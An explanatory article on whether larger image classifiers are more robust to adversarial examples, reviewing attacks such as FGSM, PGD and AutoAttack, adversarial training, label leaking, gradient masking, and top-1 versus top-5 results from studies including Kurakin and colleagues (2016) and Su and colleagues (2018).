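# Model size and the adversarial robustness of image classifiers, measured by top-1 and top-5 accuracy

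## Adversarial examples, model size, and top-1 and top-5 accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In photographs, the best-studied case, a classifier that correctly names the object will often give a different, confident answer after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. The attacker uses a network's calculations to choose the change, which is why random noise, even when much larger, rarely has the same effect. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct answers under such an attack.

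Many of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which apply small learned filters across the image in successive layers and output one score per class. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. A classification counts as correct under top-1 scoring if the true label has the highest score, and under top-5 scoring if it is among the five highest. Larger networks usually have better clean accuracy, but it is less obvious whether they also have better robust accuracy, and whether the answer is the same under top-1 and top-5 scoring. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) examines both questions using narrower and wider versions of one ImageNet network.

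### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. Croce and Hein (2020) define one in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let g be a classifier that gives every image K scores, one per class, and let x be an image that g correctly assigns to class c. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the highest score in g(z) belongs to a class other than c, the distance d(x, z) is at most the perturbation budget ε, and every pixel value of z is inside the allowed range. The first condition is a top-1 condition, since it is met whenever a wrong class outscores c, however low c then ranks.

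The distance d is usually one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, lets the attacker raise or lower each of them by up to 4. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 4/255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. A change that fits within one kind of budget can exceed the other. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the ℓ2 budget of 3 that Croce and Hein used on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, lists the customary settings as ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs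 in ten classes, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as the alternative for CIFAR-10.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. A linear unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ budget stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the effect grows in proportion to n, which is very large for a photograph. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same accumulation to occur. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the answer given by GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, with a perturbation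 no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, beyond perhaps the ability to submit queries. White-box attacks assume a lot about the attacker's knowledge, but researchers run them because they approximate the worst case. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and then tries them on the real target. A network that resists transfer attacks may still be vulnerable to white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the same seven-step attack against a hardened CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy was 87.3%.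 Robust accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself, 64.2% when they computed it on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they computed it on a copy trained only on ordinary images.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

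Here x is the original image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and x′ the attacked image. J is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J lists how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε makes every pixel change by the maximum amount allowed. FGSM is a one-step attack because it uses one gradient. It would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Where the loss curves, the best direction at x may be a poor one at distance ε.

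Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The subscript t counts the steps, α is the step size and L is again the loss. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. The attack often begins from a random point inside the region. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, which is enough to reach the edge of the region and then keep adjusting the image along it. The hardened network just described classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached similar losses each time, so they conjectured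 that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

That conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative, which isn't true for some networks. Croce and Hein point to the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. If a network's scores are very large, that probability is practically 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction in which to change the image. Multiplying all the scores by a constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the network look more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network they tested had an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% against a refined form of PGD that used cross-entropy, and 40.2% against their full set of attacks.

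That set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that doesn't flatten when the scores are rescaled, and targets in turn the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again with nine target classes. These three attacks take 100 iterations per run. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random, with 5,000 queries to the network. The network counts as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models with no random component. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all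 but one model, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for thirteen of them. AutoAttack remains the standard test in 2026. The choice of attack matters less for well-behaved networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a hardened version of ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, scores 61.7% on ImageNet under 100-step PGD and 60.1% under AutoAttack.

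### Adversarial training

An undefended network is one that has trained only on ordinary images. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the network at every step and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean images and FGSM images. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues stated the general problem as a minimum over a maximum:

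min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those within an ℓ∞ budget of 8, and δ is one of them. E is the average over images x and labels y. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful permitted perturbation, and the outer minimization looks for parameters θ that keep the average of this loss low. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice trainers approximate the solution with PGD. They run PGD on each image, then update θ in the ordinary way using the perturbed image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions. Real networks do not quite meet its conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient calculations to every training step.

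The formula also gives a reason to expect model size to matter. An adversarially trained network has to separate the whole boxes of permitted images around the data points, rather than only the points themselves as an undefended network does, and that may require a more complicated boundary than a small network can represent.

### What makes a network larger

"Larger" can mean more parameters, more width or more depth. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly filter weights. Width is the number of filters in each layer, and depth is the number of layers. Increasing width or depth adds parameters, but at different rates. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. Doubling the width of the whole network doubles both the input channels and the filters, so this layer grows fourfold, to 147,456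 weights. Adding a second layer of the original width instead only doubles the count, to 73,728. A wide, shallow network can therefore have as many parameters as a narrow, deep one.

Experiments change model size in different ways. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor of 0.5 to 2, which gave models with roughly a quarter to four times the original number of weights. In a separate test they added blocks of layers, but they considered this less controlled because extra depth changed many aspects of the architecture at once. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled a small MNIST network, and on CIFAR-10 they compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. If larger models are more robust in one of these designs, the same may not be true in another.

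### Why ImageNet allowed five guesses

Top-5 scoring comes from the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so each image has one label. A picture of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry", and nothing in the picture shows which of the two was labelled. The organisers therefore accepted up to five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label.

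The other reason to allow several guesses is that some classes are hard to tell apart, as *Top-k Multiclass SVM* (2015) argues. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) identifies a handful of ImageNet class pairs that are in effect duplicates, which no classifier can tell apart. Other pairs look almost identical to non-experts. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), for example, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues show a photograph of a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper. They relabelled all 50,000 images in the validation set, which is the basis for most published ImageNet scores. They found that a third of the images contain objects from more than one class, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

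So when a network's answer is correct under top-5 scoring but not under top-1, its first guess may not be a mistake. Among such answers, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) separates out the cases in which human annotators found both the first guess and the official label in the picture, as different objects. Top-5 scoring helps less when the label itself is wrong. *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* (Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar, 2018) gives the example of a giant panda that ImageNet labels a red panda, where a network gets credit only if "red panda" is among its five guesses.

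Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1 and top-5 error ranked the entries in the ImageNet contest in the same order, and from 2012 they used top-5 alone. But the contest images had not been attacked. Top-1 accuracy has since become the usual measure, and RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models, reports it for both clean and attacked images. Top-5 accuracy would be of little use on CIFAR-10, where five random guesses among the ten classes include the right one half the time, compared with once in 200 on ImageNet.

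### Ratios, curves and a change of order

Because wider networks were also more accurate on clean images, Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness by the accuracy ratio, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, using either top-1 or top-5 for both. A ratio of 1 means that the attack does not lower accuracy. The hardened ConvNeXt-L, with 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.8% on clean images, has a top-1 ratio of 0.76. A network can have a higher ratio than another but lower robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results, the network from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0% and a clean accuracy of 87.1%, a ratio of 0.51, while a 2020 network by Pang and colleagues has 43.5% and 80.9%, a ratio of 0.54.

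A robustness curve plots robust accuracy or the accuracy ratio against either the perturbation budget or model size. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when the budget ε is 0, and it should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If it does rise, the attack is not using its full budget effectively. A curve plotted against model size may rise, fall or peak in the middle, and the curves for two networks or two scores can cross.

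An invented example shows how the score alone can reverse a comparison. Suppose that an attack on two models leaves the true label in these positions:

| | True label first | True label second to fifth | Top-1 robust accuracy | Top-5 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 35% | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Model A is ahead by 5 points on top-1 accuracy and behind by 20 on top-5. The attack moves the true label out of first place slightly more often in model B, but the label usually stays near the top, while in model A it mostly falls out of the first five. If A were the smaller network and B the larger, the same attacked images would suggest that size reduces robustness when measured by top-1 accuracy and increases it when measured by top-5. The top-5 figures also depend on the attack's objective. An attack designed only to put one wrong class first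 doesn't need to push the true label any lower, so 50% and 70% may both overstate the models' robustness, and an attack aimed at the first five places could lower them by different amounts.

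## The 2016 experiment that made one ImageNet network narrower and wider

Kurakin and colleagues mainly wanted to show that adversarial training, which others had tried only on small images, could work on ImageNet. For the size experiment, which was one part of that work, they started from Inception v3, a 2015 convolutional network with a clean accuracy of about 78%, and scaled its number of filters by a width factor between 0.5 and 2. At each width they trained two networks, one undefended and one with adversarial training, and attacked both. The rest of the architecture stayed the same, so a difference between two undefended networks should come from their width, though it could also come from chance because they trained only one network of each kind at each width.

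### Three attacks

All three attacks have an ℓ∞ budget, which Kurakin and colleagues set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. The one-step attack, "step l.l.", is a variant of FGSM:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image. FGSM changes the pixels to raise the loss for the true label, while Step l.l. changes them to lower the loss for y_LL, so it never uses the true label.

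The two multi-step attacks come from an earlier paper by the same team, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). "Iter. l.l." repeats "step l.l." in small steps, and "basic iter." does the same with FGSM, which makes it PGD without a random start. Each step changes every pixel value by 1. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. The team chose this rule heuristically. It lets the image reach the edge of the permitted region and keeps the amount of computation manageable.

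They aimed at the least likely class because ImageNet has many similar classes. An attack that only makes the true label less likely may just change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, while an attack aimed at the least likely class may change it to an airplane. Top-1 accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

### How the defended networks trained

For adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with step l.l. versions, computed afresh against the current network. The loss was a weighted average:

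Loss = ( Σ L(clean images) + λ · Σ L(attacked images) ) / ( (m − k) + λk )

In this formula, m is the batch size of 32, k is the number of attacked images, 16, and λ is 0.3. The attacked images therefore carry 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the weight, so the network trained mostly on clean images. When the researchers attacked all 32 images instead, clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.3%, and accuracy under step l.l. at ε = 16 rose only from 75.4% to 75.8%.

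They drew the budget for each image at random between 0 and 16, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.

### Results by width

Clean accuracy rose with width in every experiment, though by less and less. The accuracy ratio removes the advantage that this alone would give wider networks under attack. Since clean accuracy rises with width, a rising ratio means that robust accuracy is rising by a larger proportion. A falling ratio does not necessarily mean that robust accuracy fell. The undefended Inception v3 classifies 78.4% of clean images correctly and 27.2% under step l.l. at ε = 4, a ratio of 0.347. A wider network with 80% clean accuracy and the same 27.2% under attack would have a ratio of 0.340.

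Among the undefended networks, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that networks become more robust until they are large enough to overfit in some respect, but they did not test this explanation. They published the width results only as curves and did not state the width at which the ratio peaked.

The adversarially trained networks improved consistently as they became wider. Under step l.l., the ratio approached 1 at twice the normal width. This was the largest size in the experiment, so the authors could not tell where the improvement would end. Under the multi-step attacks, wider networks were still generally better, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1. The top-5 accuracy curves had generally the same shapes.

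### Two extra blocks

The same paper includes a smaller test of depth, this time with exact figures. Kurakin and colleagues added two Inception blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up the network, and again trained one version with adversarial training and one without. The table gives top-1 accuracy under step l.l., with the accuracy ratio in brackets.

| Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
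|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, standard | 78.4% | 30.8% (0.39) | 27.2% (0.35) | 27.2% (0.35) | 29.5% (0.38) |
| Undefended, deeper | 78.7% | 33.5% (0.43) | 30.0% (0.38) | 30.0% (0.38) | 31.6% (0.40) |
| Adversarially trained, standard | 77.6% | 73.5% (0.95) | 74.0% (0.95) | 74.5% (0.96) | 73.9% (0.95) |
| Adversarially trained, deeper | 78.1% | 75.4% (0.97) | 75.7% (0.97) | 75.6% (0.97) | 74.4% (0.95) |

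The deeper network has higher robust accuracy than the standard one in every column. The authors concluded that it "benefits more from adversarial training", but that depends on how the benefit is measured. Adversarial training raises the standard network's robust accuracy more at all four budgets. At ε = 4, the standard network gains 46.8 percentage points and the deeper one gains 45.7. The claim fits better if the benefit is measured by the remaining gap between clean and robust accuracy. After adversarial training, that gap at ε = 4 is 3.6 points for the standard network and 2.4 for the deeper one. At ε = 16 it is 3.7 points for both.

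Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The paper also reports results for two more adversarially trained Inception v3 networks of standard depth, apparently with the same settings. Under step l.l. at ε = 8 they score 75.5% and 76.1%, compared with 74.5% for the one in the table, and the deeper network's 75.6% falls inside that range. The evidence that extra blocks help is clearest for the undefended networks, at least against this one attack. A second undefended network of standard depth scores 27.7% at ε = 4, only half a point more than the first, and the deeper one scores 30.0%.

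The attack is questionable, though. The undefended network's accuracy is 2.3 points higher at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, although robust accuracy should never rise with ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats such a reversal as a sign that the attack is flawed. Step l.l. computes its gradient at the clean image, and that gradient may be unreliable at a distance of 16.

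### The same networks under multi-step attacks

Adversarial training brought robust accuracy under step l.l. to within a few points of clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues then attacked networks of standard size with the two multi-step methods and got these top-1 accuracies:

| Attack | Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iter. l.l. | Undefended | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
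| Iter. l.l. | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iter. | Undefended | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iter. | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 1.5% under iter. l.l., a ratio of 0.02, compared with a ratio of about 0.95 under step l.l. The training helped at ε = 2, where it raised accuracy from 23.3% to 29.1%, but the authors concluded that one-step training does not give robustness to multi-step attacks.

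Whether the training appears to have helped depends on which of the two multi-step attacks is used. Under basic iter., the adversarially trained network does worse than the undefended one at every budget. The two attacks' results differ even more on the undefended network, where basic iter. leaves 25.9% of images correctly classified at ε = 16 and iter. l.l. leaves 0.7%. Both attacks have the same budget, so this network's robust accuracy against the best possible attack is at most 0.7%. The other 25 points are images for which adversarial examples existed but basic iter. did not find them.

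Basic iter. showed this weakness on four undefended networks of the Inception family. On samples of 1,000 images, it produced error rates between 73% and 79% at ε = 16, while iter. l.l. produced at least 99% on all four. Both attacks took the same number of steps, so a shortage of steps cannot explain the gap. The basic method was much more effective in later work. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), an attack of the same kind with ten steps and a budget of 16 fools undefended ImageNet networks almost every time, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) reports that its success rate on Inception v3 is 100.0%.

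Label smoothing may account for part of the 2016 result. The usual training recipe for Inception v3 uses it, setting the target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreading the remainder over the other classes. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored up to 75% under PGD but was still vulnerable to examples transferred from an ordinary network. But the later attacks that succeeded were also on Inception v3, so label smoothing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

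Twenty steps is also few by later standards. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8 and a step size of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. The 2016 attacks took 10 at that budget, which may have been too few. The paper recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack still improves. More steps would hardly change the result for the undefended network under iter. l.l., where accuracy is already near zero. But the width curves for basic iter. may largely reflect how often a weak attack fails on networks of different widths, which need not match how robust the networks actually are.

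### Label leaking

One-step training can even produce networks that do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on FGSM images instead of step l.l. images and tested it with FGSM. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% under attack at ε = 2, and 88.7% at ε = 8, where the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy was 1.16. A working attack should never give a ratio above 1, because it should lower accuracy.

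The authors called the effect label leaking and attributed it to FGSM's use of the true label. For the same image and network, a different label would generally produce a different pattern of signs, so each image attacked during training carries a pattern that depends partly on its correct label. The network can learn to infer the label from this pattern, which may be easier than recognising a partly disguised object. It can do the same with test images if the evaluator also attacks them using FGSM with the true label.

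By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. When they used step l.l. for both training and testing, accuracy under attack was between 72.0% and 73.4%, against 77.3% on clean images, so the ratio stayed below 1. They therefore recommended against testing with FGSM, or any other one-step attack that uses the true label, and suggested replacing the true label with the network's top prediction.

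They also re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. No one had noticed the leak because the attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected.

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the explanation more directly on CIFAR-10. They gave each image a random label and ran FGSM as if that label were the true one, using networks trained on FGSM images. A network that classified images by the object in them would predict the random label at most 10% of the time. A network trained with a budget of 16 predicted it more than 90% of the time, and one trained with a budget of 8 did so about 40% of the time. In another network, removing one of the 64 channels in the first layer cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0%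 but hardly changed clean accuracy, so that channel had apparently specialised in recognising the attack.

Label leaking can still occur when the training attacks avoid the true label. One network in the 2016 paper, trained on one-step attacks towards random classes, scores 76.5% under FGSM at ε = 8, slightly above its clean accuracy of 76.4%. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a stronger version of this pattern in networks trained on attacks towards the least likely class, and finds that starting each training attack from a random point helped to avoid it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It suggests a different cause, that one-step training can change the loss near an image so that a step in the gradient's direction lowers the loss instead of raising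 it. The attack then makes the image easier to classify, even if the perturbation carries no information about the label.

### Why the one-step ratios came close to 1

Gradient masking may have brought the widest network's ratio close to 1. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, retested the adversarially trained Inception v3 of normal width and found that its gradients had become poor guides for an attacker. Label leaking in the original sense was probably not the cause, because the width experiment used step l.l. for both training and testing.

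They changed the attack to move every pixel by half the budget in a random direction before computing the gradient, then use the other half for the step l.l. update. The new attack still uses only one gradient and stays within the same budget. With a budget of about 16, accuracy was 73.4% under ordinary step l.l. and 35.2% under the new attack. Two ordinary gradient steps reduced accuracy to 41.7%, so for this network a random first step helped the attacker more than a step along the gradient.

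Other measurements agree with this. Tramèr and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a single-step and a multi-step attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.13 for the undefended network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradients were on average larger than the undefended network's, so they had not shrunk as gradients do when a network's scores are very large. But the loss curved so sharply close to each image that they pointed the wrong way. Attacks computed on other networks avoid this problem. They reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to about 64%, some nine points lower than the white-box attack did, even though an attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it.

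The training objective permits this outcome. Adversarial training aims to minimize the loss under the worst permitted perturbation, but one-step training minimizes it only under the perturbation that one gradient step finds. A network can achieve this by becoming robust or by reshaping its loss so that one gradient step finds only harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues point out that highly expressive model families, which can represent very complicated functions, can do either.

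### Width and masked gradients

This makes it hard to tell what the rising one-step curve shows about size. A wider network may resist the perturbations better, or it may have more capacity to make its gradients misleading, and either would raise the ratio under step l.l. No published study appears to have retested the 2016 networks at each width with a random first step.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that larger networks may be more prone to the second outcome. In catastrophic overfitting, a network in one-step training suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the training attack. When He and colleagues trained on FGSM images with a budget of 8, this happened in epoch 23 for ResNet-18 and in epoch 15 for the larger WideResNet-28-10. With a budget of 16, it happened in epochs 10 and 4, respectively. The remedy proposed in *ZeroGrad* (2021) needed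 a stronger setting for wider networks, possibly because they have more filters. Both papers used small images and FGSM training, so they do not settle what happened in wide Inception networks trained on step l.l.

A comparison by Tramèr and colleagues makes it less likely that a larger network's advantage comes entirely from masking. They applied the 2016 training method to Inception-ResNet v2, which is larger than Inception v3, and attacked it with the random first step. Its accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 35.2% for Inception v3. The larger network also did better against two gradient steps and against transferred attacks. However, the networks differ in more than size, because Inception-ResNet v2 adds shortcut connections around groups of layers.

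The iter. l.l. curves are the best evidence on width in the 2016 paper, because that attack found adversarial examples for nearly every image at the larger budgets. But its success also leaves little accuracy to compare. At ε = 16, the standard undefended network has a ratio of 0.009. A network with twice that ratio would classify fewer than one more image in a hundred correctly, so the optimum width among such networks has little practical meaning. At ε = 2, there is more accuracy to compare, but the attack takes only two or three steps. Pan (2026) shows in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* that so few steps can be very misleading after one-step training. As one CIFAR-10 network collapsed, its measured accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD defeated it.

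The evidence that wider adversarially trained networks are more robust is therefore firm only for the one-step attack used in their training. Under multi-step attacks, wider networks tended to be more robust, but there were exceptions, and all the networks were far from robust. The peak for undefended networks is based on one network per width and on attacks that varied greatly in strength, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for other experiments to test.

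Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks. This took a lot of computation and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images, and the networks did not become robust. The researchers thought much larger networks might be necessary to resist such a large class of perturbations.

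## Size in networks trained without a defence

The undefended Inception networks of 2016 had their best accuracy ratio at an intermediate width, but there was only one network at each width, so the peak could have been chance. To look for an effect of size, some researchers have since tested published networks, which cover a wide range of sizes but also differ in many other ways. Others have trained a single design at several widths and attacked each version.

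### Eighteen ImageNet networks

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang et al., 2018) tested 18 published networks from seven families, ranging from a MobileNet with 0.5 million parameters to VGG-19 with 144 million. The networks' clean accuracy was between 41.5% and 82.7%.

They did not fix a budget and count the surviving images, because few images survive a multi-step attack on an undefended network. They measured distortion instead, meaning the smallest change that made the attack succeed, so a larger distortion indicates a more robust network. They drew 1,000 validation images, dropped those that a network misclassified, and picked a random wrong class as the target for each of the rest. For the ℓ∞ norm they ran a multi-step version of FGSM and searched for the smallest ε at which the network chose the target class. For the ℓ2 norm they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which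 has no fixed budget and looks for the image x that minimizes

‖x − x₀‖² + λ · max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

Here x₀ is the original image, t is the target class and zᵢ is the score of class i before the network converts scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the target's score rises relative to the others. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and κ is the margin by which the target's score must exceed the others.

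AlexNet, the oldest and one of the least accurate of the 18, was the most robust. Su and colleagues then fitted a line to the six networks on the accuracy-robustness frontier, those that no other network beat on both counts:

ℓ∞ distortion = [ 2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2 ] × 10⁻²

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in this formula. Halving the error rate lowers the distortion by 2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻², or 0.020, which is about 5 on the scale of 0 to 255. The last column below gives the formula's values for the six networks, not the measurements.

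| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Distortion on the fitted line (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 56.9% | 9.6 |
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 71.1% | 6.6 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 71.5% | 6.5 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 60.6 million | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 56.1 million | 80.4% | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 88.9 million | 82.7% | 2.8 |

The distortion needed to fool a network falls steadily as its accuracy rises but has no clear relation to its number of parameters. AlexNet, ResNet-v2-152 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are almost the same size, yet an attacker has to change images at least twice as much to fool AlexNet as to fool the other two.

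The formula is at best a rough guide. It has two free constants and was fitted to only six data points. Su and colleagues chose those points because they lie on the frontier, so the formula describes the best networks at each level of accuracy, not typical ones. It also gives zero distortion at an accuracy of 88.2%, which is impossible because a correctly classified image must change at least slightly before the network misclassifies it. Each network was also tested on a different set of images. The sets for the more accurate networks included harder photographs, which may lie closer to a decision boundary. However, the trend was the same when Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

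The study measured robustness only by whether the target class was the network's top prediction, so it has no top-5 robustness results. Confusion between near-identical classes does not fully explain why the more accurate networks on the frontier were less robust, because they were also less robust when the attacker aimed at the least likely class. That class was usually unrelated to the true one. In a check with Inception-v1, 96.6% of the pairs were more than five steps apart in WordNet, the concept hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes.

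### Family and size

Su and colleagues concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does, because networks of one family had similar robustness whatever their depth or parameter count. As an example, they compared AlexNet with MobileNet-0.50, which has 1.4 million parameters and was among the most vulnerable networks on every measure. The larger network was more robust in that pair, but VGG-19 has more than twice AlexNet's parameters and was less robust than AlexNet.

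Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the families also differ in architecture and training. AlexNet begins with filters of 11 by 11 and 5 by 5 pixels, while VGG uses 3 by 3 throughout. ResNets add shortcuts around their layers, and MobileNets split each convolution into two operations that need less computation. Parameter counts are also hard to compare across families. More than nine-tenths of AlexNet's parameters are in the fully connected layers at its end, so its convolutional part is small. The label smoothing usually used to train Inception networks can by itself change how well an attack works.

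The size of the input image varies too. The small MobileNet, MobileNet-0.50-160, has a width factor of 0.50 and takes images 160 pixels high and wide, so it differs from MobileNet-1.0-224 in both network width and image size. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized the images in three small datasets and trained similar networks on each version. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, although very small images also lowered it under every attack except Carlini-Wagner. Su and colleagues divided their ℓ2 distortions by the number of pixels to allow for image size, but this cannot remove an effect that is not proportional to the number of pixels.

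Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems. Among the ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks, the deeper ones took slightly larger ℓ∞ distortions to fool. The ResNets give the clearest comparison because the versions with 50, 101 and 152 layers share one design. Their parameters rise from 25.7 to 60.6 million and their clean accuracy from 75.6% to 77.8%, so robustness and accuracy rose together, against the trend across families. The Inception series is less informative because each version changed the design as well as the depth, and the largest DenseNet is wider than the other two but not the deepest. These comparisons do not show whether the extra layers or the extra parameters produced the gains.

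### An advantage that depends on the attack

An attack's success rate can be a misleading measure of robustness. Of the 18 networks Su and colleagues tested, MobileNet-0.50 was one of the easiest to fool at κ = 0, but the Carlini-Wagner attack almost never succeeded against it when the target class had to lead by κ = 40. Its scores cover a different range from those of other networks, so a lead of 40 is harder to reach. The size of a network's scores can therefore affect whether an attack works, even though it doesn't measure how far an image is from a wrong answer.

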